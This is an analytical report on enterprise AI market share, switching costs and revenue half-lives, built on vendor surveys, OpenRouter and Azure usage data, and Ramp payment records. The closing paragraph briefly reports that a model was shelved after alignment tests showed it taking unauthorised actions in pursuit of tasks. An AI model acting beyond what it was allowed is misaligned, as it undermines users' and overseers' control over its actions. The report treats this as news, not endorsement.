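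In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a report by the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not displace it. Rolfes says that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last. Rolfes does not measure those costs, and the report's high rating for Anthropic is based on the explicit assumption that they are keeping customers in place.

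The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) says startups build on whichever model is best one month and move their work to another the next. By his count, the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days, and even the models with the most loyal users on OpenRouter keep only about 40% of them after five months. The 40% figure overstates the danger to labs because it measures loyalty to a single model, so a user who moves from one version of Claude to the next would count as lost.

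Kim's data come closer to measuring switching between labs. The developers had to change their code anyway, which should have been a good time to leave, yet only 8% moved to another lab. Another 16% added a second lab and kept the first. This is evidence of inertia, at least among open-source projects, many of them small. But the old lab was offering these developers a newer model. A lab that had stopped improving could not do that, and more of its customers would presumably look for another lab.

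Inertia also matters less for customers with larger bills. If a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000, adapting a prompt by hand at Amazon's rate of 60 days costs $60,000. A 20% saving would pay that back in 150 months for a customer that spends $2,000 a month on models, and in three months for one that spends $100,000. With automated adaptation, which needs only two days of oversight, the smaller customer would break even in five months. Coding agents are harder to move than simple calls, but they also use far more tokens, so their owners have more to gain. Costs multiply for a large company with many separate applications. Verint has more than a dozen products that use models, and at 60 days each, adapting 12 of them would take one engineer about three years.

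Labs can make switching harder by offering services that work only with their own models. OpenAI has recently been closing some of its own. Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, and its prompt storage service are scheduled to end on November 30, 2026. OpenAI now tells customers to keep their prompts in their own code, where they are easier to take to a rival. It is also phasing out self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own variant of a model on examples. Fine-tuned applications needed by far the largest changes in Kim's sample, a median of almost 700 added lines, because a customer can't transfer the training to a new model.

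### When the lab forces the move

Customers who stay with one lab must also do this work, because labs regularly retire old models. Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after its release and two months after announcing the date. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 16 months after its release. Requests to a retired model fail. Newer models can also reject settings that older code uses. The latest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and developers moving to GPT-6.2 have to remove it too.

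Many developers miss these deadlines. Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, typically more than a month late. Not all of the applications had broken, since some were no longer in active use. Others failed without anyone noticing, including a program for identifying dog breeds that hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

When a lab retires a model, its customers have less reason to stay, because they have to do migration work either way. Suppose that moving to a rival takes 60 days of work. If the current model remains available, staying saves all 60 days. If the lab retires it and the replacement takes 40 days to adapt to, staying saves only 20. Verint, which faces such a change about once a year, compared models from several companies when Claude 3 Haiku was about to be retired, and then left Anthropic.

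A lab that stopped releasing models could spare its customers these forced changes. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and a lab with no new models wouldn't have that reason. Its customers could leave working code alone for years, and the slow reactions in Kim's sample suggest that many would. But the customers most likely to stay are probably those with small, neglected applications, which bring in little revenue. Owners of heavily used coding agents have large bills and engineers already working on the code, so they are more likely to try a rival's new model without waiting for a shutdown notice.

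## What surveys of business buyers say

Investment firms, pollsters and news outlets regularly ask companies which AI models they buy. The results mostly show that companies buy from several labs and seldom drop one, but they differ on which lab leads. The two best-known series of surveys come from the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. In each firm's latest survey, the lab it invested in comes first.

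### How OpenAI lost its lead

Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of company spending on model APIs fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The 2025 figures come from the firm's annual report on business AI (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) and are based on a survey of 495 US decision-makers that November.

Most of OpenAI's loss came in 2024, when its share dropped to 34% and Anthropic's doubled to 24%. Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), attributed this partly to companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. But total API spending was growing quickly. Menlo Ventures (2025) put it at $3.5 billion in late 2024, and Tully and colleagues put it at $12.5 billion a year later. On those estimates, OpenAI's API sales grew from about $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion while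 its share shrank.

Menlo doesn't see customers' bills, so it asks respondents what part of their AI work runs on each model, gives larger applications more weight, and checks the result against published revenue where it can. The 2023 baseline is unreliable because both 2025 reports give OpenAI 50% for that year, even though the mid-year update defines share by usage and the December report defines it by estimated spending. Measuring by spending gives labs with high prices a larger share, so part of Anthropic's apparent gain may come from the change of definition.

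In the next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic has 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for it in September, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Those respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) on SaaStr, a website for software businesses. That is only about 2% of the total Menlo estimates from the survey.

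Google's share fell by more than half in ten months, but its revenue probably didn't fall. Menlo's total for business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold over the year. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled.

Leadership changed even faster among open models. Chinese models accounted for roughly a tenth of companies' use of open models in November 2025. By September 2026 they accounted for 89% of US companies' spending on open models, with 61% going to Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Llama, from Meta, had 7%, though it had been the most widely used open model in business a year earlier. Tully and colleagues had already linked a decline in business use of open models to the lack of a major Llama release after April 2025. The comparison mixes usage with spending, and open models are unusually easy to swap because a hosting company can offer many of them side by side.

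### Why the surveys name different leaders

The a16z survey, by Wang and colleagues, found OpenAI far ahead at about the same time that Menlo found it trailing. OpenAI received about 56% of model spending at the 100 companies surveyed, which each had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Executives at those companies expected its share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

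Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) asks technology buyers whether their company uses a lab's models and plans to continue. In March 2026, 56% of about 500 respondents said yes for OpenAI, according to SaaStr, citing the Wall Street Journal. For Claude, 48% said yes, up from 21% a year earlier. ETR's 56% matches a16z's only by coincidence, since ETR's figure is a share of companies and a16z's is a share of money.

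Two other surveys in 2026 asked about products and platforms. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers 3,003 US business decision-makers polled in July. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, Microsoft Copilot ranked first, with 73% approving or using it. Copilot can run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of its users are indirect customers of those labs. In August, the news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 organisations about the software they use to coordinate AI agents. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that OpenAI's was the most common main platform.

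| Survey | Date and sample | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Nov 2025, 495 US decision-makers | Estimated API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| a16z, as The Decoder reports it | Late 2025, 100 large companies | Expected model spending in 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| ETR, as SaaStr reports it | Mar 2026, about 500 respondents | Companies using the models and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |
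| Morning Consult | Jul 2026, 500 respondents at the largest companies | Companies approving or using the product | 44% | 20% | 47% |
| Marshall | Aug 2026, 162 organisations naming a main platform | Main platform for agents | 33% | 11% | 24% |
| Menlo Ventures | Sep 2026, nearly 400 US decision-makers | Estimated API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Two surveys of the same buyers can rank AI vendors in opposite orders if one counts companies and the other counts spending. Suppose one company spends $10 million a year on models, 70% of it with Anthropic and the rest with OpenAI, and another spends $1 million, all with OpenAI. OpenAI leads on adoption because both companies use it and only one uses Anthropic, but Anthropic receives $7 million of the $11 million, or 64%.

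The treatment of start-ups has a similar effect. Menlo's survey covers applications built by start-ups, while a16z's excludes start-ups, including the makers of AI coding tools. Coding uses many tokens, and Menlo gave Anthropic 54% of the coding market in late 2025, against 21% for OpenAI. The a16z survey therefore misses some of Anthropic's best customers.

Company size matters among established firms too. Morning Consult found that 44% of companies with 5,000 or more employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, compared with 72% of those with 1,000 to 4,999. Small changes in a question's wording can also change which vendor leads. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), Google led OpenAI by 68% to 41% on a question that counted any company using "Google Cloud or Gemini", which would include companies that only rent Google's computers. In VentureBeat's surveys about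 agents, Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Marshall notes that the sample changed each time and treats the August figures as a snapshot.

The sponsors' investments are a reason for caution, but probably don't explain the whole disagreement. ETR and Morning Consult also found more companies using OpenAI than Anthropic. Anthropic's accounts support Menlo's ranking by spending for 2026. If businesses still supplied about 80% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, they were paying it about $54 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion from all its customers, including consumers. Net booking lowers OpenAI's figure, but consumer subscriptions probably add more than net booking removes.

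A sponsor can also influence the result by choosing whom to ask. The executives in the a16z survey came from a research vendor's database. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample wasn't random and may overrepresent companies that are advanced in using AI. Even with a random sample of 100 companies, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Adding a lab and dropping one

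In the a16z survey, 81% of companies had at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. In December 2025, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed roughly 300 executives at companies that build AI products, including some companies it has invested in. Its *2026 State of AI* reports that these companies used 3.1 model providers on average, up from 2.8 six months earlier.

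Supplier counts like these exaggerate how evenly companies divide their work. More than 63% of the companies in the a16z survey were using or testing Anthropic's models, but only 44% had them in production. In VentureBeat's August survey, 17 of the 45 organisations that used Anthropic's agent platform called it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's. If a lab falls behind, it has little revenue to lose from a company that has approved its models but barely uses them.

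Companies add AI platforms far more often than they remove them. Among the largest companies in Morning Consult's poll, 44% had added at least one platform in the past year and 5% had reduced the number they used. Another 21% had expanded their use of existing platforms, and 20% had made no meaningful change. If respondents could give only one answer, at most the remaining 10% had swapped one platform for another.

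ETR's figures fit the same pattern. Claude gained 27 points in a year, while OpenAI lost only 6 from its peak in September 2025, so most of Claude's new customers probably kept OpenAI as well. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, an analysis of the a16z results, also describes companies using Claude alongside OpenAI's models.

Menlo's mid-2025 update is the best survey evidence on switching because it distinguishes switching labs from switching models. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at start-ups that had raised $5 million or more. In the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same lab, 23% hadn't changed models, and 11% had switched to another lab. Menlo concluded that switching labs was relatively easy but increasingly rare.

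Switching alone can hardly explain the changes in market share that Menlo reported, because so few customers switched. OpenAI's share fell 9 points between the 2024 report and the mid-2025 update. If all customers were the same size, switching could have caused that drop only if nearly all the switchers left OpenAI and almost none joined it. More likely, much of the change came from new projects, second suppliers, and heavier use by companies that already had Claude. None of these counts as switching, so a lab can lose market share quickly while almost all its customers report that they have stayed.

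### The reasons buyers give

In Menlo's 2024 survey, companies that moved to a new model cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%) about equally often. In Morning Consult's July 2026 poll, among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup, 49% gave better quality as a major reason and 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, but only 22% gave lower cost. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so price may have lost less importance than it appears.

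These answers suggest that a lagging lab couldn't keep large customers through discounts alone. Companies that build AI products may be more sensitive to price, because model costs reduce their profit margins. In ICONIQ's survey, they ranked cost second, after accuracy and reliability. Price may also be regaining importance. In VentureBeat's surveys on AI infrastructure, the share of organisations that considered the cost per million tokens rose from 11% in August 2026 to 23% in September, though two monthly samples can't establish a trend.

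Security checks could help a lab that had stopped improving its models, because a customer's earlier approval remains valid when a rival releases a better model. That advantage is smaller if the customer has also approved two rivals.

Buyers' behavior is better evidence of their demand for quality than the reasons they choose from a list. Menlo found that they moved to the newest models even when older ones had become much cheaper. In the a16z survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while 46% of OpenAI's had GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues' claim that switching costs are rising rests partly on this difference. However, Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and GPT-5.2 only in December, so OpenAI's customers had much less time to upgrade.

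### From counting customers to estimating revenue

Heavy users make revenue hard to infer from the number of customers. In Menlo's 2026 survey, the average company spent about 2.5 times its planned AI budget, but the median company spent only 1.2 times its budget. SaaStr concludes that a small group of heavy users largely determines total spending. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 account for half of all spending, in equal parts. If one of them moves its work to a rival lab, the old lab loses revenue equal to 5% of total spending. If that company keeps a small account open, the old lab's adoption figure doesn't change.

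Surveys also give little information about how fast companies switch models, because most come months apart and ask what a company uses now. Menlo's mid-2025 update has one exception. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. These customers changed models within weeks while staying with the same lab. They could presumably test a rival's model almost as quickly if they had a reason to, although security reviews and a new contract might delay the move.

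Buyers' plans are a poor substitute for records of what they did. In Morning Consult's poll, 36% of respondents at the largest companies said they were likely to replace a main platform within a year, and 64% said they were likely to spend more with their current providers. More than half expected to approve additional platforms, almost half expected to consolidate on fewer, and some evidently expected to do both.

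Menlo's switching figures give a rough estimate of the revenue half-life. If all customers spent the same amount and 11% left each year, a lab would lose half its revenue in about six years. But the 66% who upgraded within their lab could do so only because it had released a better model. If they had all switched to a rival instead, 77% of customers would have left in a year, and at that rate the lab would lose half its revenue in just under six months. The survey can't narrow this range because Menlo didn't ask the customers who upgraded what they would have done if their lab had offered nothing new.

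## What usage and payment records show

Usage and payment records show which models customers used more or less from week to week, and which labs businesses paid. Like Menlo's surveys, they don't show what customers would have done if the lab they already used had offered nothing newer. Most of this evidence comes from three sources. The aggregator OpenRouter publishes token counts for each model it carries. A team that includes two Microsoft researchers has analysed records of what each business customer uses on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, reports what share of its customers pay each lab.

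### What each record misses

OpenRouter carries nearly every model on sale, but *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of the market. Most of its customers build apps, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young and startup-oriented. In late 2025, programming accounted for nearly half of tokens and role-play for about 15%. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and a16z, found that role-play and storytelling made up over half of open-model use.

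Large companies with strict security rules tend to buy directly from the labs, so they are mostly missing from OpenRouter's figures. This is another reason to expect OpenRouter's users to switch more readily than most buyers.

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, because prices differ widely between models. Nagle and Yue multiplied each model's tokens by its price. In one week of September 2025, shortly after xAI had taken a large share of tokens from Anthropic and Google, xAI's models brought in about $348,000 through OpenRouter, while Anthropic's brought in $2.7 million, about 62% of the total for the ten largest suppliers.

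The Azure records run from July 2023 to June 2025 and probably cover more established companies. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, because Microsoft began selling Claude there only later. If a company moved half its work from GPT to Claude, the records would therefore show only that it used GPT less.

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A business counts as a lab's customer in any month it pays that lab, whether it pays $20 or $2 million. The index misses free tools and anything a company pays for outside Ramp. A company that buys Claude through Amazon, or gets Gemini as part of Google's office software, may not appear as a customer of Anthropic or Google.

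Ramp's customers also use AI more than other businesses do. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported that half of them were paying for it in April 2026. Benaich cites a US Census Bureau survey from about the same time, which found that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks.

### Leading models change within months

Demirer and colleagues traced earlier use of the ten models that were most used on OpenRouter in December 2025. These models together accounted for about 60% of tokens in December, 30% in September and 20% in August. None of them had been released by February.

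This method exaggerates turnover somewhat, because the researchers chose the ten models already knowing which had won. It also treats each version as a separate model, so a lab that replaces its own product adds to the count. In programming, the leading model changed three times, from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and then to 4.5, each time right after the new version's release, but Anthropic remained the leading lab throughout.

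Labs did change rank, but more slowly. Anthropic peaked at about 50% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, after releasing Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google reached a little over 40% by mid-2025 with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and xAI gained on both from late August. The largest lab at any time had 25% to 50% of tokens, and the second largest had 15% to 30%.

In 2026 Demirer and colleagues published a shorter version of the working paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They used only the OpenRouter data and again reported frequent turnover among leading models and labs. The abstract no longer mentions their estimates of price sensitivity, which they had called preliminary, or their result on firms that use several models, which came from Azure data.

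### What a new release displaces

Fradkin (2025) studied three model releases on OpenRouter and found that use of a new model rose fast and levelled off within weeks. Some releases mostly took work from existing models, while others mostly brought in new demand. Demirer and colleagues replaced that analysis in a later paper covering six releases. For each release, they plotted daily tokens for the five most popular models at the time, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. A sudden drop in an older model's use at the launch probably means its users moved to the new one.

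Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the clearest drop in use, after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. Its use fell by almost as many tokens as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Use later shifted from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although a good deal of 3.7's use continued. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, did not visibly reduce use of any other model.

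The Azure records show a similar pattern among OpenAI's models. The share of firms using the two most popular older models was fairly flat until GPT-4o came out in May 2024, then fell steeply.

Price rarely deters customers from upgrading to a newer model from the same lab. Demirer and colleagues found that closed labs tend to launch a new version at the old version's price.

This kind of analysis would often miss moves between labs, because a company that wants to try a rival may need more than 20 days for testing and security review. Token totals also show only net movement, so if 1,000 users left Claude for Gemini while 1,000 similar users went the other way, neither total would change.

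Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example of slower switching. It was a frontier model when Google released it in spring 2025, and its share grew while use of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 flattened. Neither rival lost a large block of users at the launch. If Gemini caused the flattening, it did so by taking growth the other two would otherwise have had, but the researchers found no sudden change in usage that would confirm this.

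### Firms that use several models

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Among firms that used at least two models in June 2025, most gave their main model more than 90% of their use, though a substantial number gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues concluded that most firms were experimenting with additional models rather than dividing their regular work among them.

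These figures count models, so they are a poor measure of how many labs a firm uses. A firm with two models on Azure was usually running two versions of GPT. A firm that replaced one version with another in mid-June would count as using both, while a firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon would count as using only one model. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of a firm's spending goes to its main lab.

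Payment records give a better count of how many labs each business buys from. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), 79% of Anthropic's customers in January 2026 also paid OpenAI. About 16% of all businesses on Ramp paid both, twice as many as a year earlier. Ramp said these businesses might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap would shrink.

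*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid any AI company, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp and 70% of OpenAI's.

Ramp also found that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month in early 2026. Ramp took the similar rates as evidence that businesses weren't replacing OpenAI with Anthropic. Some businesses could still have switched, because OpenAI had about twice as many customers and so lost about twice as many. At that rate, roughly 1.5% of all businesses on Ramp would have left OpenAI in January. Anthropic gained about 3.5% that month, before subtracting the customers it lost. Even if every business that left OpenAI had gone straight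 to Anthropic, more than half of Anthropic's new customers would have come from somewhere else.

A loss of 4% a month compounds to 39% a year, far more than the 11% of companies in Menlo's 2025 survey that had switched labs. But Ramp's figure also includes businesses that gave up on AI or dropped one of two suppliers, and it leaves out businesses that moved most of their work to a rival but kept a small account.

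### How the lead can change while customers stay

These results seem to conflict. A leading model on OpenRouter keeps its lead for only a few months, yet most Claude users moved to the next Claude model, and most businesses that start paying a second lab keep paying the first.

Growth in total usage explains part of this. Lisk counted 3.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late August 2025 and 9.9 trillion six months later. A lab whose share halved over that period would have handled about 50% more tokens.

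xAI's rise shows how a rival can gain share without taking existing work. Its Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of tokens within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by partnerships with coding apps and by subsidised prices. One popular app, Roo Code, offered it free. Anthropic's share fell, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues concluded that Grok had enlarged the market. Some of that demand existed only because the model was free, so it would have brought a lab little revenue.

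Businesses can also change the ranking by adding a supplier. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 19.5% in January 2026 to 34.4% in April, when it passed OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI's share fell from 35.9% to 32.3%, about one percentage point for every four that Anthropic gained. OpenAI's share has since recovered to 40.6%, but part of the change over the year may come from a revision to how Ramp tracks vendors, described in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

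SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian expects it to become a third major competitor and push the other two to lower their prices.

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies on Ramp. The median firm in that top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business on Ramp. Many of the heavy spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. They do similar work and have similar advisers, so they may react to a new release in the same way and at about the same time.

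In the latest figures, for October 2026, Anthropic gained customers and OpenAI's share of businesses stayed flat, but spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

An app's individual users may choose which model they use. Fradkin found that many apps on OpenRouter used several models at once, and Demirer and colleagues found that users of the same coding app chose different models. If users gradually switch to another lab's model, the first lab loses revenue even though the app's maker hasn't decided to leave.

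### What price cuts can win back

A lab with an outdated model could try to keep its customers by charging less. The effect on its revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use changes when the price changes by 1%. If use rises by more than 1% for each 1% price cut, revenue goes up. Researchers have produced three quite different estimates from OpenRouter data.

| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Revenue after a 10% price cut |
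|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Companies hosting the same open model | −1.11 | Up about 1% |
| Lisk | Groups of models from one lab in one tier | −0.78 | Down about 2% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 | Down about 9.5% |

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11 by comparing the daily tokens and prices of companies that host identical open models. Comparing identical models removes differences in quality, which would otherwise distort the result because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Without this correction, the estimate was −0.55. But the −1.11 describes a choice between two hosts of the same model, such as a DeepSeek model, and customers deciding between Claude and GPT would probably respond less to price. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of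 the measured response isn't a customer's decision.

Aubakirova and colleagues drew a trend line through many models' prices and total use without correcting for quality, so a customer who pays more for a better model looks indifferent to price. Their figure usefully describes which models people use, but it's a poor guide to what would happen if one lab cut its prices.

Lisk's estimate comes closest to measuring how customers choose between labs. Closed labs hardly ever change the price of an existing model, so Lisk sorted 53 models into 20 groups, such as one lab's flagship models or its cheap ones, and tracked each group's average price over 27 weeks. To separate the effect of price from that of popularity, Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products. A group's average price can still fall without any model's price changing, if users move to a cheaper model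 in the group.

The method also requires an estimate of the whole market, including people who could have used these models but didn't. Lisk assumed the market was twice the observed use. If it is 1.5 times the observed use, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and a price cut would raise revenue slightly. If it is three times, the method produces impossible results. The estimates don't settle whether a lab would gain or lose revenue by cutting its prices, but none implies a large gain.

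All three studies measure responses to price. None of them estimates how much work a lab loses when a rival's model improves, which is what a lab that had stopped releasing models would need to know.

### Cheaper models that win little revenue

Customers don't automatically move to a better offer. Nagle and Yue compared open and closed models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but they accounted for 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue. The best open models were also catching up faster. In the first half of 2025, they took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

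Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower on tests than an open model already available. If everyone using such a model had switched to the better, cheaper open one, customers would have spent 57% to 80% less on OpenRouter in 2025. More than half of all spending therefore went to these closed models, even though switching models on OpenRouter is unusually easy.

This could reassure a lagging lab if customers stay because they trust a brand, don't want to use a Chinese model, or can't be bothered to test alternatives. But the tests may miss qualities that matter to customers, such as reliability over a long task. In that case, many of these customers already had the better model for their purposes, and their loyalty is little evidence of what they'd do if it stopped being better. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations.

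Even if inertia is the main reason, it may protect a closed lab only against open models. A closed lab that fell behind would mostly lose customers' work to other closed labs. In Lisk's estimates, when one large product raises its price by 10%, use of a typical rival of the same kind (open or closed) rises by about 1.3%, while use of a typical rival of the other kind rises by less than 0.1%.

Payment records also suggest that few businesses have moved to open models. In August 2026, 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI used a routing platform that gives access to open models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp's earlier update, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, found that cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

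Revenue can fall even when customers don't leave. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by the August update. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut some prices, and companies were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Much of the growth in use was in mid-range models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, so these customers were spending less per token while staying with the same labs.

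Kharazian reports another 21% drop in the price per token in a single month that autumn. At that rate, a customer has to use 27% more tokens each month to keep the lab's revenue from that customer level.

### An old model's decline and a lab with no successor

In these records, individual models lose users fastest. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model, then counted how many used it in each later month, including those who returned after a break. They found that about 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June used it in month five. These groups were unusually loyal, and people who started later left much faster.

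The 40% figure is probably a little high. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), a follow-up essay by the study's lead author, puts the Gemini group at almost 35% after five months and the Claude group at roughly 40% after four. The 40% figure is also a share of users, so it doesn't show how much of the original spending remained.

Aubakirova and colleagues think the loyal groups found the first model that could do a difficult job for them, then built their software around it. They compare this fit to Cinderella's slipper. That may be true of some, but there are simpler reasons for the difference. Many of a model's first users were probably established customers moving from its predecessor, while later arrivals included more people who were just trying it. Someone who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in September 2025 also had a reason to leave it almost immediately, because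 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that month.

If users left at a constant rate, even these loyal groups would shrink by half in three to four months. Businesses on Ramp were cancelling at a rate of 4% a month, which would take 17 months to halve the number of customers. The two figures cover different groups, but much of the gap probably arises because the OpenRouter figure counts an upgrade to a newer Claude as leaving.

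For that reason, neither figure can serve as the revenue half-life of a lab that has stopped improving its models. Suppose 100 customers use a lab's old model, and 60 move to its new one within five months. Without the new model, all 60 might have gone to a rival, and the lab would have lost 60% of its customers. Or 45 of them might have kept the old model because changing labs was too much trouble, and the lab would have lost 15%. Usage records can't distinguish these cases, because the lab did release a new model.

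A lab that stopped releasing new models would probably lose customers faster than the 4% a month in Ramp's data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models at the time, and some customers may have stayed because they expected the next one to be better.

Aubakirova and colleagues observed that open models whose makers stopped improving them tended to lose share to models with frequent updates. This offers some evidence about labs that release little, but not much about how much revenue a closed lab would lose, because the models were open, like Llama in Menlo's surveys, and use of OpenRouter was growing about tenfold a year.

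Some customers keep using an old model for years. In 2025, people on OpenRouter were still paying about $34 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2. But they used roughly 2,200 times as many tokens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-4 brought in less than 1% as much revenue despite costing 17 times as much per token.

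## Quarters in which a leading lab's models disappointed

The usage records cover a period when the big closed labs kept releasing better models, so they contain little evidence about a lab that has no better model to sell. Two episodes in 2026 are closer to that situation. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when commentators thought its models had lost ground to those of its rivals. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing in the autumn, around the time of a release that several early testers disliked. The episodes overlapped, and Anthropic's recovery was probably one reason OpenAI's revenue stopped growing.

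| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| July | | Anthropic's run rate is $65 billion |
| September 1 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 22 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| End of September | Run rate is about $50 billion | Anthropic's run rate is $71 billion |
| October 13 | | Google releases Gemini 4 Argon |
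| End of October | | Anthropic's run rate is $81 billion |
| November 17 | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |
| November 18 | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| End of November | Run rate is about $50 billion | |

Most of these dates come from *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 about OpenAI's trouble growing. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

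### OpenAI's strong September and flat autumn

GPT-6 Astra sold well from the start. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with its main rival, Claude Fable 5.1, and Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Demand strained OpenAI's computers. The company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

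OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) cites Bloomberg for that figure and reports that OpenAI put its run rate at about $50 billion at the end of September.

Astra can explain only part of that growth, because it was on sale for the last four weeks of the quarter. Even if September brought in $4.2 billion, a full month at the end-of-September rate, July and August would still have averaged $2.9 billion, about 30% more than the monthly average for the second quarter.

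OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

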